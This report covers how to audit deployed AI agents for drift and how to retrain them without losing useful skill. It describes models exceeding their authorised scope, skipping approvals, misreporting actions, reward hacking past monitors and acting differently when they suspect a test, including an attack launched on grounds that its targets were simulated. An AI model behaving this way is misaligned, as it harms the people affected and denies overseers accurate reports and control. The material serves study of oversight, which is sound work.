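An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor chooses a margin, the largest acceptable change, and must then show that the data rule out anything bigger. Elcock and colleagues used a margin of 5 percentage points when they measured how training changed models' conduct. With that margin, the auditor usually calculates a 90% confidence interval, a range of changes reasonably compatible with the results, and counts the model as equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two tests, one against a large fall and one against a large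 rise, each with a 5% chance of error.

The table applies both rules to four possible audits. The scores show how often each model flagged a doubtful identification.

| Tests per model | Vetted model | Current model | 90% interval for the change, in points | Significant change? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 86% | −11.5 to +3.5 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 90% | 89% | −3.3 to +1.3 | No | Yes |
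| 1,000 | 90% | 86% | −6.4 to −1.6 | Yes | No |
| 5,000 | 90% | 88% | −3.0 to −1.0 | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, the agent would pass under the common rule even though it may have become 11 points worse. In the last row, the agent has almost certainly got worse, but by less than the force said it would tolerate. If the true rate for both models is still 90%, the force needs about 620 tests per model for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

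A margin of 5 percentage points is too wide for rare and serious failures. If the vetted agent invents an identification in 1% of cases, that rate could rise fivefold, to 5%, and still fall within the margin. The force needs a narrower margin for such failures, which requires more tests.

### How many tests an audit needs

An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of passing 300 tests without a failure. If an agent passes all 300, the force can therefore say with about 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. An agent that handles 10,000 doubtful identifications a year could still leave up to about 100 unflagged.

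Finding a change takes more tests than setting an upper limit, because both models' results vary by chance. For failure rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of tests per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real change, called the power, at 80%. The formula gives about 765 tests per model for a rise from 1% to 3%, about 2,300 for a rise from 1% to 2%, and about 280 for a rise from 1% to 5%.

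On 765 tests, a model that fails 1% of the time will fail about 8, and one that fails 3% of the time will fail about 23. If the vetted checkpoint fails 8, the current model would have to fail at least 18 for the rise to be statistically significant. The force could write that number into its rule.

These calculations assume that the tests are independent. Results from three hundred versions of one blurred photograph are little guide to how a model will handle reports from a different sensor, so the force needs tests that are varied as well as numerous.

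Testing several kinds of conduct raises the chance of a false alarm. If an audit checks 15 kinds, as Elcock and colleagues did, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, an unchanged model will set off at least one alarm 54% of the time. Repeating any failed check on fresh cases, and acting only if it fails again, reduces this to about 4%. But the audit must then detect real drift twice, so if each check has 80% power, the chance of catching it falls to 64%.

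### Choosing repeatedly with one test set

Keeping tests out of training isn't enough if developers keep using them to choose between models. Suppose each drifted model has a 5% chance of passing the audit by luck, and the force retrains and retests after each failure. The chance that at least one of n drifted models passes is then 1 − 0.95^n.

| Drifted models tested | Chance that at least one passes |
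|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

After twenty attempts, the force will more likely than not have a model that passes the audit but has a bad habit. It can select repeatedly without meaning to, by searching many checkpoints for one that passes or by trying many mixtures of old and new weights.

A second, sealed set of tests helps. The force uses the first set as often as it likes, then runs the chosen model once on the sealed set. If luck on one set is unrelated to luck on the other, the chance that any of twenty drifted models passes both is about 5%. But once the force retrains a model because it failed the sealed set, that set has become part of the selection too, and the force needs new tests.

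Fresh cases can't reveal a failure that occurs only in conditions missing from both sets. If both contain only daytime photographs, a model that doesn't flag doubtful night-time identifications can pass any number of fresh cases.

### OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex because the model behaved worse than its predecessor. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and the other of reporting what it had done.

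According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, or tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. It also sometimes misreported which actions it had taken.

The model had improved in other ways. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less prone to "laziness", or giving up before a task was finished. She told The Wall Street Journal, as Boston 25 News (2026) reports, that developers must balance staying within scope against carrying on when a task becomes difficult. The armed force could face the same choice, since an agent may get through more reports partly because it no longer stops to ask.

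The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had set a demanding baseline. In OpenAI's test of whether models go beyond their intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible, it did so in 0% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products. A model that had regressed from GPT-6 Astra might still have looked like progress if it had been compared with GPT-5.6 Sol instead.

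Even so, a score of 0% on one test doesn't show that a model lacks the fault. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI tested models with simulated supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out an unauthorised attack. The two tests concern similar conduct but rank the two models in opposite orders.

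OpenAI said it would look for the cause of the regression and keep refining the model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Because the company found the problem before release, it had nothing to roll back. It released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later.

The new model still had the old problem. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card, OpenAI's description of its tests. GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI may have judged this regression small enough to accept. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it applied the same standard both times, because Jain had described the standard in words, without a number. A margin published in advance would let them check.

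### The US rule on re-testing weapons

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, says that any change made to a system after its initial operational testing must go through verification and testing again, to make sure that critical safety features haven't degraded. The directive, reissued in January 2023, covers semi-autonomous weapons and weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

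The directive calls for regression tests, automated where feasible, to check that software still does what it did before. The tests must also identify any new operating states, and each new or revised state needs further evaluation. A weapon whose operating state changes through learning therefore has to be tested again, just as it would after engineers rewrote its software.

The directive requires testing when the system changes, rather than on a fixed schedule like a monthly audit. This suits a weapon that receives new weights twice a year. It is harder to apply to an agent that writes to its memory every hour, because somebody has to decide which notes amount to a change in the system. The directive also sets no numerical failure rate, so the responsible officials must choose the size of the test and the margin.

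The force's report-sorting and planning agents don't select and engage targets, so a rule like this one probably wouldn't cover them. But an unflagged identification could reach the person or weapon that does. An armed force that wanted the same protection would have to adopt it voluntarily, perhaps by re-testing the agents after every retraining and once a month in between to catch drift in memory.

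### When a model recognises a test

All these calculations assume that an agent behaves the same way in the audit as it does at work. It may not if it has evaluation awareness, meaning it recognises that it is probably being tested. For example, a model might flag every doubtful identification during a test but leave them unflagged at work.

AISI measured this awareness in four models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gave them the role of research assistant inside an AI company and opportunities to sabotage safety research. Another model played the users and made up the results of the assistant's tool calls. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but people reviewed a sample of these and found only false alarms.

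The researchers looked for test awareness in two ways, one of which was to search the models' output for any mention of a test. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning.

The researchers' other method was to show models two transcripts and ask which was more likely to come from an evaluation. This measures whether a model can recognise an evaluation, but a model may have that ability without using it during a test.

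They also separated two causes of awareness, a simulated environment that looks fake and a task that is itself unusual. The researchers took records of AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran the same kinds of task in their simulation. Models could barely tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. The best was right 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so the environment was fairly convincing. Models identified the sabotage scenarios much more easily, often explaining that the situation was more sensitive than everyday coding.

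An agent's suspicion that it is being tested may do less damage to an audit when the task itself causes the suspicion. If a real high-stakes assignment would arouse the same suspicion, the agent's conduct in the test can still predict its conduct at work. For example, an agent that has spent months on routine reports might well suspect that real reports from a war are a test.

That suspicion can be dangerous in itself. In July 2026, during an AISI evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers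 found similar results in other companies' models.

They advise evaluators to treat bad conduct in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An agent that sends a convoy down a mined road because "this is probably an exercise" has failed the audit. Good conduct is harder to interpret because the agent may have suspected a test and behaved well for that reason.

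OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card that thezvi quotes. An operator who can't rely on audits alone can also monitor the agent while it works. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes the usual method, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions and written reasoning and can stop the agent before it causes harm. But the accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), concludes that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

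An auditor can't solve the problem by discarding every case in which the agent mentions being tested. If the agent did so in 90% of 765 tests, only about 77 would remain, and even if it failed none of those, its failure rate could still be nearly 4%. The agent may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Making audits more realistic

One response is to make tests harder to tell from real work. In September, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried two ways to do this in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. Both build on Petri, an openly available tool in which an auditor model invents a scenario, plays the user and writes the results of tool calls.

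In the first method, critique refinement, the auditor drafts its next message and a copy of the model under test criticises anything that looks artificial. The auditor rewrites the message, and the copy picks the version that looks more like real use. In the main experiments, the auditor wrote four drafts at a time, revised each twice this way and kept the best.

The researchers then showed each model an audit transcript beside a real one and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit about half the time.

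| Model | Audit chosen as more realistic, standard method | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The audits became more realistic for every model, but all four could still usually identify them. The models also mentioned less often that they were being tested, although GPT-5.5 had rarely done so before. As Ahlqvist and colleagues point out, the rate of these mentions is a lower limit on awareness, while the ability to pick out an audit when asked is probably closer to an upper limit.

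The second method places the model inside the software it would use in practice, such as Claude Code, with the usual instructions and tool descriptions. In coding tests, this raised the rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but by no more than about three percentage points for four other models. Combining the methods worked better than either alone. The armed force could likewise run the audit through the agents' normal reporting system, with the usual report format and backlog.

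Models also behaved differently in more realistic audits. The harm was usually explicit in the standard tests, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In the realistic versions, the harm was part of routine work or built up gradually, and the model more often went along with it, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 reported actions it hadn't performed and skipped required approvals during long tasks. These failures are similar to the ones the armed force worries about, and a less realistic audit might have missed them.

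GPT-5.5, by contrast, showed worrying conduct less often in the more realistic audits. Much of its earlier misconduct had consisted of drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic audits seldom created the conditions that led to them. Making an audit more realistic therefore doesn't always make it stricter. If the force improves its tests, it has to run the new version on the vetted checkpoint as well, or it may mistake a change in the test for a change in the agent.

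Making the auditor's messages more natural also led it to follow its original instructions less closely, especially when GPT-5.5 supplied the criticism. Only about 9% of GPT-5.5's critiques took the test's goal into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. An audit meant to test whether agents flag doubtful identifications could turn into a natural conversation about fuel supplies. The gains in realism persisted in the audits that stayed on the subject.

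Tests can also be drawn from real work. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. An armed force could withhold some past surveillance reports from training and replay them once it knew which identifications had been wrong. But important cases are scarce. If one report in a hundred contains a doubtful identification, 54,000 reports would supply only about 540 useful tests.

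### How often auditors find a hidden habit

A fixed test measures only the behaviours its designers thought to include. Auditors can also explore a model freely, looking for anything odd, but until recently nobody had a good measure of how often this works. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides one by planting habits in models and testing whether an auditor can find them.

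Researchers trained four copies of Llama 3.3 70B to show each of 14 behaviours, including flattery, excessive deference to users, invented citations and secret loyalty to a country, which gave 56 models. Half the models learned their behaviour from conversations that showed it, and the rest from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them, using either a milder or a stronger method, not to admit the behaviour when asked.

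The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations for each model with each set of tools.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of investigations with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the model under test continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Tools that examine a model's internal activity generally helped less, and one meant to make models more honest reduced success to 22.3%.

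The auditor's success depended heavily on how a model had acquired its habit. With the best tool, the auditor found the behaviour more than 80% of the time in models trained on documents. In models trained on example conversations, the same tool gave only a modest improvement, which largely disappeared after the stronger training against admissions. A working agent picks up habits from examples of its own work, so it may be more like the models trained on conversations, which were harder to audit. But nobody trains the armed force's agents to hide what they do, so their habits may be easier to find.

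Some behaviours were also much easier to find than others. In ordinary conversation, the auditor identified an unusual concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations but deference to users in only 17. When it could also read transcripts of Petri's tests, it identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 and deference in 41, while its overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. Using two different methods may therefore reveal more than running the better one twice.

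The headline rates make the auditor look more useful than it is, because an operator who received ten guesses would have to check them all, and at least nine might be wrong. A vetted checkpoint makes the checking easier. The operator can put the same questions to the checkpoint and the audited model, and drop any guess that describes both equally well. When a guess holds up, the operator can turn it into a fixed test for later audits.

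An exploratory audit that finds nothing is weak evidence of good conduct. If the force's auditors had the same 35.5% success rate, they would miss habits like these nearly two-thirds of the time.

### What auditing costs

An audit does not change the agent, so it causes no direct loss of skill. A false alarm can cause an indirect loss if it leads the force to roll back a healthy model, which is another reason to repeat a failed test before acting.

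The direct burdens of an audit are computing, staff time and delay. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 3% takes 765 tests on each of two models, or 1,530 in all. The force can halve this number by reusing the vetted checkpoint's results, as long as the tests and surrounding software stay the same.

Making audits more realistic takes a lot of computing. Ahlqvist and colleagues had to extend a standard audit from 30 turns to 235 to use about as much computing as critique refinement. For Sonnet 4.6, picking the most realistic part of each long audit gave a realism rate of 18%, against 28% for critique refinement on the same scenarios, but the long audits found more worrying conduct. Longer audits may therefore be better for an operator who doubts that its agents notice tests, while one who suspects they behave well only when watched has more reason to use the computing for realism.

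People still have to read some of the results. AISI pairs an automated monitor with manual review to catch cheating, and its sabotage study relied on human reviewers because the automated grader raised false alarms. If a reviewer needed ten minutes per transcript, reading all 1,530 would take 255 hours. Reading only the failures and a random tenth of the rest would take about 30 hours.

Delay can be the biggest drawback. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) puts the gap between the cancelled model and its replacement at nearly two months, during which customers went without GPT-6.1 Astra's improvements. An armed force that holds back an update may likewise be withholding better information about which roads flood.

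The force can avoid that delay by letting the agents work while it audits them, but then a bad habit continues until an audit catches it. With monthly audits, a habit that starts at a random moment will last half a month on average before the next audit. If each audit has an 80% chance of catching it, the habit will last about three-quarters of a month on average, or 23 days. Weekly audits would shorten this to about five days, at more than four times the cost.

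## Keeping useful skills while removing drift

A full rollback erases useful learning along with drift, so several research teams have looked for ways to remove only the drift. To compare their results, an operator needs a measure of how much skill each method preserves.

### Measuring retention

Retention compares the skill left after a corrective with the skill gained during deployment:

retention = (score after the corrective − score before deployment) / (score after deployment − score before deployment)

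Suppose the armed force's agents sorted 60% of reports correctly before deployment and 80% after it. A full rollback returns them to 60%, so retention is (60 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0%. A repair that leaves them at 75% has a retention of 15/20, or 75%. Retention is negative if the repair leaves the agents worse than before deployment.

The retention figure is unreliable when the agents learned little during a deployment. If they improved by only 2 points, an error of 1 point in the final score changes retention by 50 percentage points.

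Some methods prevent drift during training, so there is no drifted model to correct. For these methods, the "score after deployment" below is the score of a model that learned from comparable data without the method. The same comparison works for drift. If the conduct score falls by 40 points in ordinary training and by 10 with the method, a quarter of the drift remains.

### How often to reset

A simple model illustrates why retaining skills matters over a long deployment. Suppose skill grows by 2 points a week and drift by 0.5, and the force accepts at most 5 points of drift. It then has to act every 10 weeks. If it uses full rollbacks, the agents' skill gain climbs from 0 to 20 points and drops back to 0 each time, averaging 10 points.

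Now suppose a corrective removes all the drift but retains half of the skill.

| Ten-week cycle | Gain at the start | Gain at the end | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Second | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Third | 15 | 35 | 25 |
| Fourth | 17.5 | 37.5 | 27.5 |
| Long run | 20 | 40 | 30 |

The gain settles into a cycle in which each correction removes 20 points and the agents regain them before the next one. At retention R, its long-run average is 10 × (1 + R) / (1 − R) points, or 70 points at 75% retention.

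Rolling back only part of the way removes skill along with drift. The checkpoint from week 5 has 10 points of skill and 2.5 points of drift, so the agents reach the limit again after another five weeks. Their gain moves between 10 and 20 points and averages 15. Every checkpoint in this model has four points of skill for each point of drift, so none within the limit has more than 20 points of skill. To do better, the force needs a method that affects skill and drift differently.

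In the model, skill and drift each grow at a constant rate, but real training often departs from this. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that doubling the length of training on an easy set of coding problems, from 400 steps to 800, did not significantly change the models' performance or their rate of cheating. If drift levels off below the limit, the force never needs a reset.

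Drift can also speed up. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, trained a chat model on five fields in turn and measured its safety after each. The score fell by 13.1 points, then 16.8, 17.9, 10.9 and 7.8. An operator who assumed every loss would match the first would have expected a total fall of 39 points after three fields, but the actual fall was 48. The later losses were smaller only because the model had few refusals left to lose.

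The model also assumes that the force acts as soon as drift reaches the limit. If the force audits every four weeks, drift could exceed the limit by up to 2 points before anyone notices. Finally, the model assumes that each correction halves all the skill gained since the start, including skill that survived earlier corrections. If a correction halved only the latest ten weeks' learning, the gain would rise by 10 points every cycle indefinitely.

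### Restricting updates with SafeAnchor

SafeAnchor, published in April 2026, tries to slow drift while a model learns one field after another. It works on adapters, or small sets of extra weights. A training update changes many weights at once, and researchers call each possible combination of changes a direction. The method follows these steps:

1. Run 500 safety examples through the model, some of them harmful requests that it should refuse and others ordinary requests that it should answer. Find the directions that affect these answers most. In each layer, about eight directions accounted for 90% of the effect.
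2. During training, remove the part of each update that lies along those directions. If an update would move the weights 3 units along a protected direction and 4 along an unprotected one, only the 4 remain. Apply this less strictly in layers that matter less for safety.
3. Add a KL penalty on the safety prompts, using the model from before the current field as the reference policy.
4. After each field, test the model on 200 harmful prompts. If its refusal rate has fallen more than 5% below the original rate, train it for another 200 steps on a mixture of safety and task examples.
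5. Find the sensitive directions again and merge them with the old ones.

Step 3 resets the reference after every field, which could let small changes add up, but the test in step 4 always compares the model with the original. The penalty uses forward KL, which preserves behaviour the model shows only occasionally better than reverse KL does. Reverse KL also gave a safety score 1.8 points lower.

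Guo and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and programming. Their safety score averages refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from social bias.

| Training method | Safety score | Task score | Retention | Drift left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 38.2 | – | – |
| Ordinary training | 43.6 | 62.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary training with 10% safety examples | 64.8 | 60.9 | 93% | 56% |
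| Safe LoRA, which adjusts updates after training | 61.3 | 57.8 | 80% | 63% |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 | 95% | 13% |

The results for a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, were almost the same, with 94% retention and 12% of the drift left. Restricting the updates accounted for most of the safety gain, raising the score to 82.4. The penalty then added 1.3 points and the repairs 1.5. Applying the restriction equally strictly in every layer lowered the safety score to 79.6 and the task score to 58.3.

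SafeAnchor slows drift but doesn't stop it. The safety score still fell by about 2 points per field, to 81.6 after five. Slowing drift is valuable because, in the reset model, halving its growth doubles both the time between full rollbacks and the average gain. The prompts that trigger repairs come from the same benchmark as the refusal test in the final score, which could have inflated the score slightly, though the repairs added only 1.5 points.

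The method also protects only what its examples cover. General safety examples don't show agents flagging doubtful identifications, so an armed force would have to include cases that the vetted agents had flagged correctly.

### Protecting skill during a repair

If a model has already drifted, an operator can train it to correct its conduct while protecting the new skill. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) presents one such method, called orthogonal gradient projection.

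The method starts with a hundred or two examples of each ability that the operator wants to keep. For each ability, it computes the gradient g, the direction in which a change to the weights would increase the model's error fastest. A small change Δ alters the error by about g · Δ, which is zero if Δ is at right angles to g. The method therefore subtracts from each safety update s the part that lies along g:

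new update = s − (s · u) u

where u is g scaled to a length of 1. With several abilities, it removes the part along each independent direction.

The approximation holds only for small changes, so the method has to recompute the directions as the model changes. In one set of runs, Sun and colleagues recomputed them every five steps, and the model answered 3.35% of a hard set of factual questions correctly, about the same as before safety training. When they never recomputed the directions, it scored 1.50%, no better than without protection.

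The table shows results for supervised fine-tuning on safety examples.

| Model and test | Original | Ordinary safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, resisting harmful requests | 44.8 | 90.5 | 87.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, following instructions | 64.3 | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, coping with deliberately altered text | 77.6 | 69.5 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, resisting harmful requests | 56.6 | 97.3 | 94.8 |
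| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | 67.3 | 57.1 | 60.3 |

With projection, Qwen and Llama both kept more than 90% of the improvement in resisting harmful requests. Projection prevented 82% of Qwen's loss in following instructions but only 31% of Llama's. It hardly helped Qwen handle altered text, probably because the protected examples concerned helpfulness and truthfulness. Training with projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary safety training.

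These models started with general abilities and had learned nothing during deployment, so the figures don't measure retention as defined here. An armed force could try the method by protecting the skill of sorting reports while it retrains its agents to flag doubtful identifications. It would have to choose the protected examples carefully, because if they came from recent logs in which agents failed to flag doubtful identifications, the method would protect that habit too.

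### Choosing the training examples

Another approach changes the training data rather than the training method. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, April 2026) examines which harmless examples most damage a model's safety. The researchers used the length of each example's gradient to measure how strongly it would change the model's weights. Many of the examples with the largest gradients had very short answers to prompts that the model would normally have answered at length.

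Bach and colleagues' method first discards examples on which the model's error is unusually small or large. It then computes the pull of each remaining example and keeps the 20% of the batch closest to the median. They trained three models this way on four tasks, one after another, and also tried keeping the examples with the weakest pull. Each cell in the table gives the share of attacks that got a harmful answer, followed by the average task score.

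| Model | Ordinary training | Moderate pull | Weakest pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7%, 59.1 | 10.2%, 60.9 | 8.4%, 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2%, 46.5 | 18.3%, 46.4 | 13.3%, 44.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6%, 54.2 | 6.0%, 58.1 | 3.0%, 56.3 |

Selecting examples made every model safer without noticeably reducing task performance. Using less data explains only part of the safety gain, since a random selection left the attack rate at 31.1% for Qwen2.5 and 11.8% for Qwen3. The task scores average old and new tasks, so some of the improvement comes from forgetting less, and retention can't be calculated from them. Selection also required 51% more computation.

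In the same tests, a KL penalty barely helped Qwen2.5, leaving its attack rate at 33.5%, and slightly raised the rate for Qwen3. Kaczér and colleagues, by contrast, found that such a penalty removed more than 90% of general misconduct. The two teams used different training data and different tests of conduct, so a penalty that works in one setting may not work in another.

Selecting examples by how hard they pull on the weights could also discard the most important lessons. If a familiar report code changes its meaning, examples of the new meaning will probably pull hard because they contradict the model's predictions. An armed force would need to check that these examples were kept.

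SAFE-DRIFT, published in November, takes account of which direction an example pulls in as well as how hard. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, start with a few examples of the wanted skill, a set of reference prompts on which behaviour should stay the same, and a large pool of possible training data. They estimate how sensitive the answers to the reference prompts are to each direction, then look for the change in weights that improves the skill most without exceeding a drift budget, written ρ. The best change is proportional to

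(F + αI)⁻¹ × (the direction that improves the skill fastest)

Here F holds the sensitivities, I is the identity matrix, and α is a number chosen to meet the budget. The formula divides the movement in each direction by that direction's sensitivity plus α. Suppose α is 1 and two directions with sensitivities of 25 and 1 would improve the skill equally. The method divides by 26 and 2, so the weights move 13 times as far along the safer direction. The method then picks the examples whose combined effect on the weights comes closest to this ideal change and trains on them in the usual way.

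Jung and colleagues also measured entanglement, the share of available examples that would improve the new skill partly by moving the weights in sensitive directions.

| New skill | Entangled examples | Gain in skill: random selection, SAFE-DRIFT | Change elsewhere: random selection, SAFE-DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 31% | 13.6, 13.2 | Stereotyping: +0.54, +0.15 |
| Following instructions | 26% | 3.5, 4.1 | General knowledge: −0.8, +0.5 |
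| Medical questions | 77% | 3.3, 1.5 | Truthfulness: −6.9, −3.8 |

In programming, SAFE-DRIFT kept 97% of the gain in skill, although the differences in stereotyping were small compared with the variation between runs. In medicine, it prevented 45% of the loss in truthfulness but lost 55% of the gain in skill. An operator can compute the entanglement figure before training to learn whether a conflict is likely.

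The budget ρ also gives a rough guarantee that the average chance of an unwanted answer on the reference prompts will rise by at most √(ρ/2). The programming test's budget of 0.00001 allows a rise of about 0.2 percentage points. The medical test's budget of 1 would allow a rise of 71 points, so the guarantee was of little use there. Jung and colleagues caution that the approximation may fail for reinforcement learning, where a model can move much further from its starting point.

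### Retraining a restored checkpoint on reviewed records

These methods suggest a fuller recovery plan in which the force could restore the vetted checkpoint, review the deployment records, remove the bad ones and train the restored model on the rest. This could recover a lot of skill. In earlier research cited in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), models trained only on correct attempts often performed nearly as well as those trained by reinforcement learning.

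The closest test of such a plan is an experiment by Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They took records of leading AI models working on programming tasks, removed the half that involved cheating, and trained Qwen3-32B on the rest. The trained model cheated on fewer than about 5% of 99 new tasks. When the researchers told it to cheat, it did so on about 30%, the same as before training. Removing only a fifth of the cheating records did not keep the rate that low in ordinary use. The experiment used other models' records and a single training run for each method, so it doesn't show what would happen with an agent's own history.

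Reviewers should read an agent's reasoning as well as its results, because even a perfect review of results can miss reasoning that may teach bad habits. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, researchers encouraged GPT-4o-mini to cheat on coding problems, kept only 146 answers that did not cheat, and trained models on them without the encouragement. This increased cheating by GPT-4o. It reduced cheating by GPT-4.1, which had already cheated often, but by less than standard training did. The likely cause is the reasoning included with the answers. Half of it mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. Similarly, if an agent considered how to avoid rework before correctly flagging a report, training a restored model on that example might teach it to look for ways around flagging.

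Reviewers can also check for cheating during training. The developers of MiMo-V2.6, a Chinese model, regularly checked its records and gave no reward for confirmed cheating. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the share of confirmed cheating stayed below 2% throughout. That figure excludes any cheating the checks missed, which can be substantial. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a number game with three ways to cheat and penalised the only one their monitor could detect. The model stopped using that one entirely but used another in about 26% of attempts, which the monitor did not detect.

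An alternative called GRAFT gives the model two sets of extra weights. Records that the monitor flags update only one set, while all other records update both. After training, the operator deletes the set that learned from the flagged records. Before the deletion, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts at the number game. Afterwards it almost never cheated in any way, and its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the original model's.

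Deletion can also remove useful skills, because unflagged records help train the parameters that the operator deletes. In small test environments, GRAFT often left models worse at the task than a simple penalty did. An operator also has to set up GRAFT before the drift begins, so it can't remove drift from an agent that was trained without it.

### Whether skill and drift can be separated

All these methods rely on the assumption that a model can lose the drift and keep the skill. Mixing old and new weights gives a rough baseline for testing this. If skill and drift both shrink in proportion to the share of new weights, an equal mix keeps 50% of each. A method separates them only if it keeps a larger share of the skill than of the drift.

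| Method | Skill retained | Drift left |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAnchor, three fields | 95% | 13% |
| SAFE-DRIFT, programming | 97% | 28% |
| SAFE-DRIFT, medical questions | 45% | 55% |
| Removing "safety directions" after training | 33% | 42% |

The last row comes from *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, in which Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption directly. They trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed from the result the directions in which earlier safety training had changed the weights most. Removing half the directions from Qwen2.5-3B reduced its gain in mathematics from 12 points to 4, and the rise in its harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 0.52 to 0.22.

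Across five models, usefulness and harmfulness fell together. The updates from training on mathematics and from training on harmful answers also overlapped more than expected by chance. Ponkshe and colleagues concluded that no simple set of directions encodes only safety, so filtering out directions to remove harmful behavior will usually reduce skill too.

This seems to contradict SafeAnchor, which also relies on protected directions, but the two experiments differ in timing and data. SafeAnchor restricts updates throughout training, so the model can find another way to learn the task, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues removed directions after training. Safe LoRA, which also acts after training, did much worse than SafeAnchor in Guo and colleagues' comparison. SafeAnchor was also tested on harmless fields, while a fifth of Ponkshe and colleagues' examples taught the conduct they wanted to remove.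 Drift therefore looks easier to separate from useful skills when it is a side effect of learning a task than when the training data teaches it directly. Schreiber and Goldstein's early stopping fits this pattern, since it kept 93% of the task for insecure code but failed for reckless medical advice.

In some cases, the skill and the drift are partly the same behaviour. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which gave up less easily than its predecessor but was more likely to exceed its authorisation. Suppose a planning agent learns to keep trying when a system rejects a convoy route. Trying again is useful if the system timed out, but if an officer has closed the road, looking for another system that will approve the route is misconduct. The agent can't learn this difference from training records that contain only time-outs, but it might learn it from pairs of cases that differ only in the reason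 for the rejection.

An intended change can also look like drift. An agent that sorts surveillance reports may have to describe explosives in detail, which a general-purpose model often refuses to do. A penalty for departing from the reference model on standard safety prompts would hinder this learning, and an audit built from the same prompts would count it as a failure. The force has to decide which refusals it still wants before it measures how many the agent has lost.

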